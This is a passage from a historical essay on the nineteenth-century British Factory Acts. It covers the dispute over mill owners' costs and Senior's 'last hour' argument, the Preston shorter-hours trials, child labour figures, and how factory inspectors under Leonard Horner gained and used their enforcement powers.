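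Senior wrongly assumed that a mill making less yarn would have the same costs, when it would use less cotton and coal and pay less to workers on piece rates. His own figures imply that most of the costs were of this kind. He said the owner turned over his £20,000 of raw material and wages every two months or so, which is about five times a year and accounts for the whole £100,000.

Suppose, more cautiously, that £70,000 of the mill's yearly costs rise and fall with output and the other £35,000 stay the same. Closing an hour earlier cuts output by 1/11.5, or 8.7 per cent. Revenue falls by £10,000 and costs fall by about £6,100, so the owner still makes a profit of about £6,100. In general,

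new profit = old profit − *h*(*R* − *V*),

where *h* is the fraction of working time lost, *R* is the old revenue and *V* is the part of the old costs that varies with output. An hour's loss wipes out the profit only if *V* is zero, which would mean that the owner bought the same amount of cotton however little he spun.

| Yearly costs that vary with output | Net profit after losing one hour a day | Net profit after losing an hour and a half |
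|---|---|---|
| None, as Senior assumed | Nothing | A loss of £5,000 |
| £70,000 | £6,100 | £4,100 |
| £100,000 | £8,700 | £8,000 |

The table assumes that workers produce no more per hour than before. If they produced about 9.5 per cent more, the mill would make as much in ten and a half hours as it had in eleven and a half, and the owner would lose nothing. A cut to ten hours would require hourly output to rise by 15 per cent.

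Senior did not expect any such rise because he thought the work was light. He had seen girls in the mills standing with their arms folded while they watched the machines. His argument about foreign trade was better than his argument about the last hour. Foreigners bought three-quarters of the industry's output, and the fine spinners estimated that a ten-hour law would raise prices by 16 per cent. Senior feared that customers abroad would then turn to foreign mills, whose costs would fall as they grew while British costs rose.

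Karl Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, ridiculed the calculation thirty years later. His simplest reply was that a mill working shorter hours would use up less cotton and machinery, so the owner would save money as well as lose it. He then recalculated the effect of a ten-hour day using his own theory of value, but mistakenly took one hour off the day instead of an hour and a half.

Leonard Horner, the factory inspector most willing to argue with the owners, answered Senior in 1837. He doubted that owners made only 10 per cent, because so many men had made fortunes in cotton after starting with borrowed money. But he did not challenge Senior's claim about the last hour, and he agreed with the owners' main prediction, that a ten-hour day would have "the most fatal consequences".

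### What the owners' accounts showed

The dispute was mainly about how much of a mill's spending was fixed, meaning it stayed the same however long the machines ran. The table gives each side's estimates, as collected by Toms and Shepherd. The estimates exclude the cost of raw cotton.

| Source of the estimate | View of a ten-hour law | Fixed cost per pound of yarn |
|---|---|---|
| Birley and Hoole, 1833 | Against | 1.25 pence |
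| Greg, 1833 | Against | 1.78 pence |
| Kenworthy, 1842 | For | 0.30 pence |
| Ashley, 1844 | For | 0.29 pence |
| Horner, from two mills, 1842 | Inspector | 1.25 and 0.76 pence |
| The Ashworths' own calculation, 1840s | Against | 3.78 pence |
| Toms and Shepherd, from the Ashworths' accounts for 1845 | Historians | 1.86 pence |

These mills did not all spin the same yarn, and a pound of fine yarn takes more work than a pound of coarse, so the fairest comparison is between the two Ashworth figures. When the brothers answered the ten-hours campaigners, they put their fixed costs at about twice what their accounts support.

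Robert Hyde Greg told the royal commission of 1833 that he spent £13,401 a year, apart from cotton, to spin 880,000 pounds of yarn. Under the ten-hours Bill he expected to spin 727,000 pounds and still spend £12,730. His output would fall by 17 per cent but his costs by only 5 per cent. For that to be true, about 71 per cent of his costs had to be fixed, including a good part of the wages. He also said he allowed 5 to 10 per cent a year for depreciation, but Toms and Shepherd found no such charge in his ledgers.

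E. C. Tufnell, the commissioner who heard Greg's evidence, published the accounts of an unnamed mill to show how little the whole trade earned. Toms and Shepherd matched the figures for 1829 to 1831 with Greg's private ledgers for Quarry Bank. Between 1829 and early 1833, Quarry Bank lost an average of 2.3 per cent a year on its capital, while the family's mill at Bury made 8.8 per cent. Part of the Quarry Bank loss also came from bookkeeping, because the partners counted the mill's rent and interest as costs of production and then credited the money to themselves.

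John Welsford Cowell, another of the commissioners, cross-examined the owners in his district about their figures and made his own survey of costs. He found that spinning cost much more abroad than in Britain, which weakened the argument about foreign competition. Ministers ignored his analysis when they drafted the 1833 Act, but the *Mechanics' Magazine* printed a digest of it in 1834, and the ten-hours campaigners later used the same reasoning.

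William Kenworthy, a Blackburn manufacturer, calculated in 1842 that cutting the week from 69 hours to 60 would add three-eighths of a penny to the cost of spinning a pound of yarn and a farthing to the cost of a yard of cloth. John Fielden cited these figures in the Commons in 1844 and asked whether the trade was so close to ruin that an extra farthing a yard would destroy it.

Kenworthy's forecast is hard to reconcile with Toms and Shepherd's inference that he counted only 0.3 pence a pound as fixed cost. Spreading 0.3 pence over 13 per cent less yarn adds only about a twentieth of a penny a pound. The rise he forecast, three-eighths of a penny, requires about 2.5 pence of cost that does not fall with output. He may have assumed that owners would keep weekly wages the same despite the shorter hours. If so, Fielden's farthing allowed for more of the cost than his opponents realised.

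A small rise in the cost of producing yarn could still take a large share of the profit. Toms and Shepherd calculate that cutting the Ashworths' week from 69 hours to 60 would have reduced their yearly profit by 25 per cent, from £2,712 to £2,032, if hourly output stayed the same. Owners had good reason to fight a law that might cost them that much, though those who called it ruin were exaggerating.

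The true loss might have been somewhat larger, because Toms and Shepherd assume machines lose value only as they run. Senior thought new inventions made a machine obsolete in eight or nine years, and a machine goes out of date just as fast when it is idle.

### The eleven-hour trials at Preston

An owner could use his accounts to work out what he would lose if people worked fewer hours at the same rate, but not whether their rate would stay the same. Robert Gardner tested this at his two large factories in Preston, where he cut the day from twelve hours to eleven on 20 April 1844. Workers on daily pay kept the same wage. Spinners and weavers stayed on piece rates, so their earnings give a rough measure of how much they produced.

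Marx quotes the weavers' average earnings, which were 10s. 1½d. a week from early January until the change and 10s. 3½d. over the ten weeks after it. If the piece rates stayed the same, the weavers were producing about 11 per cent more per hour, slightly more than enough to make up for the lost time. After about a year the firm reported that it was getting the same output at the same cost.

The Spectator reported on a meeting in March 1845 at which Gardner's workers discussed the trial. The bookkeeper had compared the ten weeks before the change with the ten weeks after and found that spinners were earning twopence a week more. For one six-week period no spinner had been off sick, which he said had never happened before. One weaver said the people in his department would go down to ten hours even if their wages fell somewhat. The manager and all the overlookers sat through the meeting, so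 anyone who disliked the new hours had a reason to keep quiet.

Accounts differ on whether Gardner also speeded up his machines. The bookkeeper said he had not, and the head of the carding room said the same of his own machinery. But Marx left out the spinning and carding results because the machines there had run 2 per cent faster. A 2 per cent increase could not by itself make up for losing one hour in twelve, and the looms ran at the old speed according to both accounts.

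The trial had other weaknesses. The wage figures compare winter and early spring with late spring and early summer, when workers had better light and might be healthier anyway. The weavers wanted a ten-hour law and knew that a good result would help them get one. Gardner also had no similar mill working twelve hours to compare with his own. The report after a year partly resolves the seasonal problem, and Marx mentions similar results at two other firms, Horrocks and Jacson. But the owners who tried shorter hours were volunteers who probably expected good results.

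The Peel Web's *A Wise Factory Owner* reprints an 1845 statement by an unnamed owner, probably Gardner. He wrote that workers did more bad work in the last hour or two than in the first nine or ten. About twenty years earlier, he had asked some thirty young women in his Manchester warehouse to work twelve hours instead of eleven, and they got hardly any more done. When he raised the day to thirteen hours, they did less than before. But these women set their own pace, whereas spinners and weavers had to keep up with an engine.

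Horner thought the main difficulty with shorter hours was lost output. In 1845 he reasoned that a competent owner already ran his machines as fast as he could without damaging them, spoiling the yarn or exhausting the workers, and that workers on piece rates already did as much as they could sustain. He concluded that a mill could not make as much in eleven hours as in twelve. But the speed a person can sustain depends partly on the length of the day. Horner later cited his 1845 opinion as an example of how badly he had underestimated both machines and people.

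### Output, profits and effort after 1847

Parliament's ten-hour day got only a short and imperfect test because of the relays and the compromise of 1850. Still, the mills now ran much less than the 69 hours a week that Senior had called comparatively short, and the industry kept growing. Between 1850 and 1856, spindles in British factories rose from 25.6 million to 33.5 million, and power looms from about 301,000 to 369,000.

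Profits rose too. In the samples of cotton firms that Toms and Shepherd cite, the return on capital averaged 6.6 per cent from 1836 to 1847 and 11.8 per cent from 1849 to 1860. The predicted collapse did not happen, but the comparison does not show that shorter hours made mills more profitable, because the earlier period includes the severe depression around 1840. The factory inspector Howell pointed out in 1855 that if Senior had been right, every cotton mill in the country would have been losing money since 1850. According to Marx, Senior later became an energetic supporter of the factory laws.

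Owners made up for the lost time partly by running better machines faster. Between 1839 and 1862, spindle speeds rose from 4,500 to 5,000 turns a minute on throstles and from 5,000 to 6,000 on mules. The engineer James Nasmyth told Horner in 1852 that steam engines were doing at least 50% more work for their weight than a few years before. In one report, the inspectors wrote that mills were producing at least as much as they had when the day was two hours longer, and that shorter hours had prompted the improvements.

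The inspectors were probably only partly right about the cause, because machines had been getting faster for decades. Lord Ashley told the Commons in 1844 that a man following a pair of spinning mules had walked eight miles a day in 1815 and twenty or more in 1832. Competition had already given owners a reason to buy faster machinery, and shorter hours added another.

Workers were paid by the piece, so those who produced as much in the shorter day earned the same unless the owner lowered the rate, but they often had to work harder to do it. Parliament had limited the length of the working day but let owners set the pace. In 1863 an MP named Ferrand passed on a complaint from workers in sixteen districts of Lancashire and Cheshire that one person now minded three looms alone, where one person with two helpers had once minded two. The inspectors praised the shorter day, but one of them suspected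 that the strain of keeping up with faster machines was contributing to deaths from lung disease.

### Did the Acts reduce child labour?

Before the Act of 1833 came fully into force, people feared that owners would dismiss every child under thirteen. Senior found in 1837 that only four of the mills he visited had done so. Children who left the mills did not necessarily stop working. Thomas Ashton, a mill owner at Hyde, asked a small boy in one of his coal mines what he was doing there, and the boy answered, "Working in mine, till I am old enough to go into factory."

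Nardinelli argued that new machinery and rising incomes were already reducing child labour, which implies that the Acts only hastened a decline that would have happened without them. He concluded that they "did not cause the long-term decline in child labor" (quoted in Cafe Hayek, *quotation of the day 4165*, 2023).

Part of the technological change was the move from water to steam power. On Nardinelli's lowest estimates for the two kinds of mill, an industry that moved entirely from water to steam would cut its proportion of children by a third without any law. He also counted the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that needed less skilled attention, as part of the change. Its effect on the proportion of children is less certain, since Senior described it as replacing adult spinners.

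The figures that Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, collected from surveys of cotton mills support an early decline.

| Town | Workers under 18, 1816–19 | Workers under 18, 1835 |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 47 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Stockport | 58 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Preston | 65 per cent | 47 per cent |

The 1833 Act was only partly in force by 1835, and few people had obeyed the earlier Acts. Galbi suggests another reason for the decline. The first mills relied on children because adults who had never worked in a factory were poor at the work. Once those children grew up, owners could hire experienced adults. Among Manchester and Stockport mill workers surveyed in 1818 and 1819, half had started before the age of ten and only 8 per cent at 21 or older. In 1838 mills employed fewer children per man in towns with a larger cotton industry, as one would expect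 if those towns had more trained adults to choose from.

The number of young workers can also rise while their share of the workforce falls. Galbi reports that employment in Manchester's cotton factories grew by 4.9 per cent a year between 1815 and 1841. At that rate, the number of workers under eighteen would have nearly doubled between the two surveys, even though their share fell from 47 to 39 per cent.

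This helps to explain why other historians think child labour grew during a period when Nardinelli thinks it declined. Humphries (2012), in *Childhood and child labour in the British industrial revolution*, used working men's autobiographies and found that child labour rose sharply in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, in old trades as well as in the new factories. In *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution* (2000), she had already questioned Nardinelli's treatment of child labour as a sensible response to the Industrial Revolution. She doubted that a theory built on individual choice could explain why families sent young children into such dreadful workplaces.

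The newest evidence goes against Nardinelli on timing. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) compared cotton factories' age certificates and school records with the 1851 census. It found that the census had missed about a third of children's factory work, and that neither technology nor the early Acts had reduced child labour quickly. In a 2026 summary, You and Tertzakian say that factories' use of children intensified until at least the middle of the century, when it involved nearly 60,000 children under thirteen.

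Counts of children after 1833 can be too high or too low. They are too low where children passed as older than they were. In 1837 Horner believed that at least half the children working with certificates for age thirteen were really twelve or younger. William Cooke Taylor's figures for Manchester show the number of younger factory children halving between 1835 and 1839, but they probably exaggerate the fall for this reason.

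But the law could raise the number of children at work while shortening each child's day. Many mills that used relays hired three children for eight hours each in place of two for twelve. Horner described a father whose two sons had together earned six shillings a week at the mill. He later sent their nine-year-old brother as well and still received six shillings, while the two older boys had time for school and football. After 1844, when the limit for younger children fell to six and a half hours, a mill needed two of them to cover a full day. Some of the growth that You and Tertzakian found may therefore reflect mills dividing the same work among more children.

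## How factory inspectors gained the power to enforce the law

Parents could pass off a twelve-year-old as thirteen because hardly anyone could prove otherwise. This lack of information was only one weakness of the early Acts. A law binds employers only if someone has the capacity to enforce it, which means legal powers, staff, money, information and independence. The officials of 1802 had some of these powers but almost none of the rest.

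### Enforcement before 1833

The Act of 1802 required magistrates to appoint two visitors a year who had no connection with the mills. The visitors could enter a mill whenever they liked and report on it in writing, but they were unpaid. In the Act of 1833, Parliament admitted that magistrates had not properly carried out this rule and that owners had evaded the law partly because it lacked officers to enforce it.

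Parliament also relied on informers, who could receive half of a fine of £10 to £20. Hutchins and Harrison explain why this failed. Outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so only the workers could inform. Witnesses told Sadler's committee that a worker who informed could not find another job in the district. Many spinners employed children themselves, so an informer might have to accuse his workmates. Parliament also shortened the time allowed for a complaint from three months to two in 1825, and to three weeks in 1831.

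In 1833 Lord Ashley proposed raising the penalties. His Bill would have required owners to swear every quarter that they had obeyed the law, and those who lied would have been tried for perjury. The fine would have doubled for a second offence and tripled for a third, which would also have carried a prison sentence. But heavier penalties would not have helped a worker who was afraid to complain.

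The Lancashire operatives demanded that the law stop the engines. This was a better answer to this problem because anyone outside could tell whether a mill was running, so nobody would have to testify about a particular child. A meeting of Manchester master spinners also petitioned for a limit on the engines' running hours, though most owners did not want it set at ten.

Other manufacturers told the royal commission of 1833 that only regular inspection would work. The commissioners observed that this advice came mainly from owners who wanted other mills to keep the same hours as their own. These owners asked for officials who lived in each district. The commissioners thought that too expensive and proposed travelling inspectors instead.

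### What the Act of 1833 gave the inspectors

The Act provided for four inspectors for the whole United Kingdom, and gave them powers that police, ministers and judges normally hold separately. An inspector could enter any working mill by day or night, question people on oath and demand a register of the children. He could also make rules, which bound the owners after he had published them in a local newspaper for two weeks.

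He could also try cases himself and imprison a witness who refused to appear. The official form for recording a conviction let him convict on what he himself had seen, so he could be both witness and judge in the same case. The owner could not appeal, except over forged documents.

The penalties were much weaker. Fines ranged from £1 to £20, but the court could reduce a fine below £1, or cancel it, if the offence was neither wilful nor grossly negligent. An owner also paid only one penalty a day for each type of offence, so making thirty children work too long in one day cost him no more than doing it to one child.

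The inspectors' assistants, called superintendents, could enter the schoolroom and the counting-house but not any room where manufacturing took place, so they could check the register of children but not compare it with the children at the machines.

The Act also removed an older safeguard. Since 1825 mill owners and their fathers and sons had been barred from sitting as magistrates in factory cases, and the Act of 1831 had extended the ban to their brothers. The new Act repealed the Act of 1831 without replacing the ban, so an inspector who chose not to try a case himself might have to take it to magistrates who were manufacturers themselves.

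### Appointments, pay and hospitality

Ministers filled the new posts through personal connections. Leonard Horner, a geologist and former linen merchant, visited Lord Brougham, the Lord Chancellor, in February 1833, hoping for work under one of the government's coming measures. He served on the royal commission and then became inspector for Scotland, Ireland and the far north of England. In 1836 he moved to Lancashire. *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (Cawood, 2020) quotes a Short Time Committee member who dismissed Horner's three colleagues as "a briefless lawyer", "a broken down merchant" and "a poor aristocrat".

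Each inspector earned £1,000 a year, a large salary, but at first he paid for his own travel and lodging, so every extra visit cost him money. Mill owners offered dinners, beds and the use of their carriages, and the inspectors accepted. Many workers saw this as proof that the inspectors were on the owners' side.

Horner began with some sympathy for the owners. In May 1833 he wrote to his daughter from Gloucestershire that the mill children there were rosy-cheeked and well fed, and that any interference would do harm. Four years later, after seeing Lancashire, he told Nassau Senior that very many owners cared "not a straw for the children" and that only the law could control them. He continued to dine with manufacturers, but he also prosecuted them.

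The assistants were harder to trust. Horner had five by the end of 1836, and the Home Secretary had probably chosen many of them. One, John Heathcote, was slow to account for fines he had collected, and another, Charles Trimmer, appeared to be pocketing some. Daniel Webster, who had been transferred twice and had a reputation for favouritism, came to Horner in 1839. He lasted less than a year before Horner found that he had taken money from mill owners. His replacement did no work and claimed two weeks' wages when he was dismissed.

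The Act encouraged some of this by letting the court give half of any fine to whoever brought the complaint. In August 1837 Horner told his superintendents never to accept any part of a fine and to make it known that they had no personal interest in a prosecution. He then worked to improve their pay. From 1844 they could reclaim travel costs and 12 shillings for each night away from home, and in 1850 the government admitted them to its pension scheme. The inspectorate's yearly budget more than doubled between 1834 and 1847, to £11,614.

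Cawood argues that the inspectors reformed their own office well before Parliament reformed the civil service. By 1856 candidates for junior posts faced tests in ten of the twelve subjects on the Civil Service Commission's list, more than almost any other department required. His case is strongest for these junior posts, since applicants still looked for patrons when Horner's post fell vacant in 1859. That year Horner angered two Home Secretaries by demanding a corrupt assistant's resignation without asking them first.

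### Proving a child's age

An age limit can work only if somebody can establish how old a worker is. England and Wales had no civil registration of births until 1837, so an official birth certificate could not prove that a child was nine until 1846, or thirteen until 1850. Baptism records existed, but parents could forge or alter them.

The Act of 1833 therefore relied on appearance. A surgeon or physician examined the child and certified that it had the ordinary strength and appearance of a child of nine. An inspector or magistrate had to countersign the certificate within three months. If he refused, the parents could ask the local magistrates to overrule him. To work more than nine hours a day, a child needed a further certificate, which eventually had to show that the child was over thirteen. A family could try any doctor in the neighbourhood, so one strict doctor could do little good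 alone.

On 23 November 1838 Horner noticed a very young-looking girl in a mill near Bury who had been working twelve hours a day for more than two years. Horner reports in *Inspectors of Factories* that her father employed her as his piecer and admitted she was between eleven and twelve. Her certificate, dated August 1836, gave her age as thirteen when she was little more than nine. Horner trusted the surgeon who had signed it, so he concluded that somebody had obtained it by fraud, and he believed the mill owner had not known.

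The case shows how heavily the evidence depended on people with a reason to lie. The father gained his daughter's full wage and an assistant, and the girl could hardly contradict him. Horner thought such parents and spinners were as much to blame as the owners.

He looked for measures of age that did not depend on anyone's word, and tried height and the state of the teeth. Neither could give an exact age, because children grow at different rates. But a doctor who had to record a measurement would find it harder to sign a certificate for a child who was obviously too small.

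By 1840 the inspectors had gained control over which doctors could issue certificates, and the Act of 1844 gave certifying surgeons a formal place in the system. Martin, in *Leonard Horner*, notes that Horner still made his surgeons judge a child's strength and appearance after reliable birth certificates became available. A birth certificate could prove that a child was thirteen, but not that the child was fit for full-time work. Martin thinks Horner probably had no legal right to require this further check.

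### What changed in 1844

The Act of 1844 took away the inspectors' powers to try cases and make rules. The rule-making power passed to the Home Secretary, though many of the inspectors' existing rules became part of the Act. Martin says the inspectors had asked for some of these changes. An official who investigated, prosecuted and judged the same case could easily be accused of unfairness. Horner was already taking important cases to magistrates.

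In exchange, the inspectors gained a better organisation. Their assistants became sub-inspectors and could now enter the rooms where people worked. A London office with a clerk and a messenger kept the records together. Owners also had to fence dangerous machinery. The commissioners of 1833 had wanted inspectors to have power over fencing, but that year's Act did not grant it.

The extra staff probably mattered more than the lost powers. An inspector could try a case only if he knew about it, and four men could visit very few mills themselves. Martin counts eight assistants in 1833 and fifteen in 1845. Once the assistants had the right to enter mills, each could gather evidence that previously only an inspector could collect.

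The change also made the inspectors fully dependent on magistrates, and Horner knew from experience what that could mean.

### Lenient magistrates

In June 1837 Horner prosecuted the Ashworths at Bolton for several offences, including employing children without certificates. The Ashworths were respected employers, and Henry Ashworth belonged to the same statistical society as Horner. The owners sat beside the four magistrates in court. The magistrates dismissed three charges on technical grounds and convicted on three. They fined the firm the minimum, £3 in total, plus 51 shillings in costs.

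Horner prosecuted the firm again in May 1840 for employing a child under thirteen, and this time he produced a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted it. The magistrates agreed that the offence had taken place but acquitted the firm because it had not been wilful or grossly negligent. They fined the child's father 20 shillings instead.

Some magistrates were stricter. In 1843 the Bury magistrates fined another firm 20 shillings and held that owners were responsible for what their overlookers did. The Act gave magistrates wide discretion, so some lenient decisions were lawful, and a few may have been fair, since a manager could hardly check every certificate. But in 1840 a select committee publicly criticised the Lancashire magistrates and recommended keeping mill owners off the bench in factory cases.

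Martin describes other difficulties in court. Witnesses depended on the accused for their living, and magistrates could ignore clear signs that an owner had intimidated witnesses. A small gap in the wording of the law could also defeat a strong case.

### Staggered shifts and *Ryder v Mills*

The most damaging loophole appeared after the ten-hour law of 1847, because the legal working day for women and young persons still spanned fifteen hours. Work and meals took up eleven and a half hours, and some owners scattered the other three and a half through the day as unpaid breaks, at different times for different people.

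The inspectors could then no longer tell who was breaking the law. A sub-inspector who found a girl at her machine at eight in the evening would not know whether she had worked nine hours or thirteen. To find out, he would have had to follow her from dawn or rely on the owner's records and frightened witnesses.

The inspectors disagreed about relays. James Stuart, who had replaced Horner in Scotland, publicly defended them. Horner prosecuted owners who used them, but he complained in 1849 that magistrates had supported him in only one of seven cases.

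The Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, also tried to hold Horner back. His department wrote to Horner that it was "inexpedient" to prosecute owners for breaching only the letter of the Act. Cawood dates this message to August 1849, but it was probably sent in 1848. Horner answered that relays violated the Act's whole purpose, and asked whether Grey was ordering him to stop. Grey replied that he did not mean to interfere with the inspectors' discretion. The inspectors kept their independence but could not count on the government's support.

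The Court of Exchequer settled the legal question against the inspectors in February 1850, in *Ryder v Mills*. Under the Act of 1844, young persons' hours counted from the time when the first of them began work in the morning. The inspectors took this to mean that all young persons had to finish by the same time. The judges held that an Act imposing penalties had to state plainly what it prohibited, and that this one had not plainly prohibited breaks scattered through the day.

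The ruling left the inspectors with a ten-hour limit they could rarely enforce. The compromise of 1850 lengthened the working week but made violations easy to prove. Women and young persons could now work only between six in the morning and six in the evening, so a sub-inspector who found one of them at a machine at eight in the evening had all the evidence he needed. The Act of 1853 extended this rule to children.

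Later prosecutions show how useful this was. A page in The National Archives' *Reports of Inspectors of Factories* lists six employers whom inspectors took to court in 1862. Five of the cases depended on the time of day. Three employers had people at work after 6 p.m., and two had people at work after 2 p.m. on a Saturday. The sixth case was about missing surgeons' certificates.

### How inspectors' reports led to new laws

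The 1833 Act required the inspectors to report to the government twice a year and to meet twice a year to make their rules as similar as possible. The government published the reports, and newspapers printed long extracts. MPs who wanted stronger laws had previously relied on witnesses chosen by a campaigner, but they could now quote an official who had been inside the mills.

The reports were especially useful when enforcement failed. An inspector could describe an offence, explain why the court had let it pass and propose wording to close the gap in the law. Horner sent draft Bills to the Home Office whether or not it had asked for them. He helped prepare the Act of 1844, and in 1853 Lord Palmerston, then Home Secretary, asked him to draft the Act that ended children's relays.

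The inspectors also needed information from workers. In 1844 Sir James Graham warned the inspectors that contact with the Short Time Committees would harm the public service. Horner met the committees anyway and encouraged his sub-inspectors to listen to them. The committees gave him tips, but meeting them also gave hostile owners a reason to call him partisan.

Historians have often credited the inspectors with a large part in the growth of regulation. Bartrip (1982), in *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875*, quotes Oliver MacDonagh, who called their appointment "a step of immense, if unforeseen, consequences". But inspectors could not pass laws themselves, and their proposals succeeded when a minister or a group in Parliament wanted a remedy, as with relays in 1853. When employers organised against the inspectors, Parliament could just as easily reduce what they could demand.

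### The dispute over fencing machinery

Power travelled from the engine to the machines through long turning shafts, many of them overhead, and leather belts. A loose sleeve or a slipping belt could pull a worker round a shaft and kill or maim him. The Act of 1844 required owners to fence this equipment securely. Many owners thought it absurd to fence a shaft seven feet or more above the floor, because they believed nobody could touch it by accident. The inspectors answered that workers climbed up to clean the shafts and replace belts.

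Magistrates often agreed with the owners. In 1850 Horner asked Grey to condemn magistrates who had refused to convict an owner for leaving high shafts unfenced, but Grey would not. In 1854 the inspectors began to press harder for fencing, and the owners organised in response.

Henry Ashworth was president at the first meeting of their association, in March 1855. Speakers accused Horner of a "vindictive spirit" and hoped that, as "a very old man", he would soon retire. The group became the National Association of Factory Occupiers, which arranged for the writer Harriet Martineau to publish a pamphlet against "meddling legislation", a phrase from its title. In November the association petitioned Grey to remove Horner.

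Grey refused, although he had already rebuked Horner and told him to moderate the language of his reports. Horner did not moderate it for long. In an 1856 report he wrote that certain magistrates and manufacturers were deliberately defeating the purpose of the fencing law, and he refused to revise the passage when the Home Office asked.

The association had more success in Parliament. Under an Act of 1856, owners had to fence only the parts of shafts that children, young persons and women were likely to touch while passing or doing their ordinary work. Owners could take disputes about other parts to arbitration. A man who climbed up to mend a belt therefore had less protection than before, even though a shaft was as dangerous to him as to a boy. The law now distinguished protected persons from free agents on safety as well as on hours.

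In 1856 the employers clearly won. They could not dismiss Horner, so they had the law he was enforcing changed. Martin calls the inspectors' long campaign for fencing "mainly successful", which may be fair over Horner's whole career, since there had been no general duty to fence machinery when he started.

### The inspectorate by 1878

Parliament tried local enforcement again in 1867, when it gave local officers the main responsibility for small workshops. It moved that responsibility to the factory inspectors in 1871. The Act of 1878 extended the inspectors' authority to almost all manufacturing, according to the Science Museum Group's *Ministry of Labour (H.M. Factory Inspectorate)*.

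| | 1802 | 1833 | 1844 | 1878 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Visitors could enter and report | Inspectors could enter, make rules and try cases | Inspectors could enter and prosecute, but not make rules or try cases | Similar powers over almost all manufacturing |
| Staff | Two visitors a year, where magistrates appointed them | Four inspectors and eight assistants | Four inspectors and, by 1845, fifteen sub-inspectors who could enter workrooms | A chief inspector and 55 sub-inspectors |
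| Money | No pay | Salaries, but inspectors paid their own travel | Travel expenses for sub-inspectors | Salaries and pensions |
| Information | Visitors' written reports | Registers and certificates from any local doctor | Certificates from appointed surgeons | Birth certificates and fixed working hours |
| Independence | Visitors could have no interest in mills | Ministers appointed inspectors through patronage | Still patronage | Tests for junior posts since the 1850s |

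According to Martin, the number of sub-inspectors rose from 20 in 1864 to 35 in 1868 and 55 in 1878, but she thinks there were never enough. The Acts of 1867 had brought whole industries and a very large number of small workplaces under regulation. Finding and visiting these small workplaces took more time than inspecting one big mill with the same number of workers.

The inspectorate also came to need a single head. Each inspector ran his own district and answered only to the Home Secretary, which had worked while Horner acted as the unofficial leader. After he retired in 1859, Alexander Redgrave and Robert Baker fought for seniority, and a Home Office inquiry of 1868 found "great quarrelling and disorganisation". In 1876 a royal commission recommended appointing a single chief inspector. Redgrave took the post two years later, although trade unionists thought he favoured employers.

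### Why inspectors prosecuted so few owners

Horner tried to avoid going to court. Martin says Horner usually dealt with missing certificates or notices by talking to the owner and getting a promise. He was more willing to prosecute over working hours, but mainly when an owner had ignored a warning or broken a promise.

The sociologist W. G. Carson argued in the 1970s that this restraint changed what a factory offence meant. So many respectable owners broke the law that inspectors could not treat them all as criminals, and breaches became a normal part of business that officials managed by persuasion. Peter Bartrip and Paul Fenn replied in 1980 with a simpler explanation, that inspectors preferred persuasion because they had few staff and little money, and court cases took time away from factory visits.

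These explanations can both be true. Horner felt close to the better manufacturers, and he was also short of time. In 1838 one of his four superintendents spent more than a month just compiling figures that the House of Commons had ordered. Martin also points to unclear law and hostile magistrates, which made prosecution risky. The growth in staff does not show which explanation mattered more, because the number of workplaces grew as well.

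In 1984, A. E. Peacock challenged the gloomy view of the courts, arguing that the inspectors had prosecuted successfully between 1833 and 1855. Bartrip (1985) questioned this conclusion in *Success or failure?*, while Nardinelli (1985) proposed an explanation for the success in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts*. Peacock (1985) replied in *Factory Act Prosecutions*, asking whether the two sides shared a hidden consensus.

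Individual cases can support either side. Horner won half his charges against the Ashworths in 1837, but only one case in seven in 1849, when most of the dispute was about relays. The conviction rate also depends on what one counts. The six employers on the page from 1862 illegally employed 22 workers between them. If each worker was a separate charge, the inspectors withdrew 17 charges, usually in return for the employer paying costs, and won the other five.

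| What counts as a case | Convictions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Charges that the inspectors pursued to the end | 5 of 5 | 100 per cent |
| Employers taken to court | 5 of 6 | 83 per cent |
| All charges | 5 of 22 | 23 per cent |

The five fines ranged from £1 to £3 and totalled £8. The employers paid more in costs, £11 8s. 3d. So an inspector who withdrew a charge was not letting the employer off, and avoided the risk of losing. This one page may not be typical of the whole country, but it shows how bargaining could produce a very high or a very low rate from the same cases.

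### Why a high conviction rate does not show high compliance

A conviction rate covers only the cases that reach court. Inspectors chose which cases to bring, and they had good reason to choose ones they could win.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Offences in a year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Offences discovered | 100 | 50 |
| Offences prosecuted | 20 | 40 |
| Convictions | 18 | 24 |
| Conviction rate | 90 per cent | 60 per cent |
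| Share of all offences punished | 1.8 per cent | 24 per cent |

District A has a higher conviction rate than District B, but also ten times as many offences. Its inspectors find few of these offences and prosecute only the clearest cases. District B's inspectors take weaker cases to court and lose more often, but an owner who breaks the law there is much more likely to be punished.

The size of the penalty matters as well. The Ashworths paid an average of 37 shillings in fines and costs for each conviction in 1837. At that rate, an offence in District A costs an owner about 8 pence on average, and one in District B nearly 9 shillings. An owner who cared only about money would break the law whenever he expected to gain more than this average cost.

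Cawood says it was cheaper to pay the fines than to stop employing children illegally. That is plausible for a large mill, but he gives no calculation. Owners also cared about more than money, and a public trial could embarrass a man proud of his reputation. Henry Ashworth wrote in 1836 that Horner was fining people in every town and that "even the most respectable do not escape". Soon after arriving in Lancashire, Horner started proceedings against 114 owners after inspections of 596 mills. News of this probably changed some owners' behaviour before anybody visited them.

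In January 1839 Horner thought that most mills fairly observed the main rules. He was well placed to judge, but he knew that news of his arrival travelled fast and that offenders then hid what they were doing. In 1849 a visit to the Bracewell brothers' mill at Earby, in Yorkshire, found nothing wrong. The following night an anonymous message came from the workforce, and a sub-inspector named Jones found under-age children hidden in the latrines.

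## Why displaced handworkers won no comparable protection

In the 1830s, a factory inspector could limit the hours of girls working at power looms in a weaving mill, but could do nothing for the handloom weavers nearby, who were losing their trade to those looms.

Two groups of handworkers asked Parliament to protect their livelihoods. The men who finished woollen cloth wanted it to enforce old laws against certain machines, and the cotton weavers wanted a legal minimum wage. Both failed, although the weavers' main champion in the 1830s, John Fielden, later carried the Ten Hours Act through Parliament.

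### The cloth finishers and the old statutes

Woollen cloth comes off the loom with a rough surface. Skilled men called croppers raised the loose fibres and cut them level with heavy hand shears. Their work was threatened by the gig mill, which raised the fibres, and the shearing frame, which cut them. One frame could do the work of four men, according to the website Songs from the Age of Steam.

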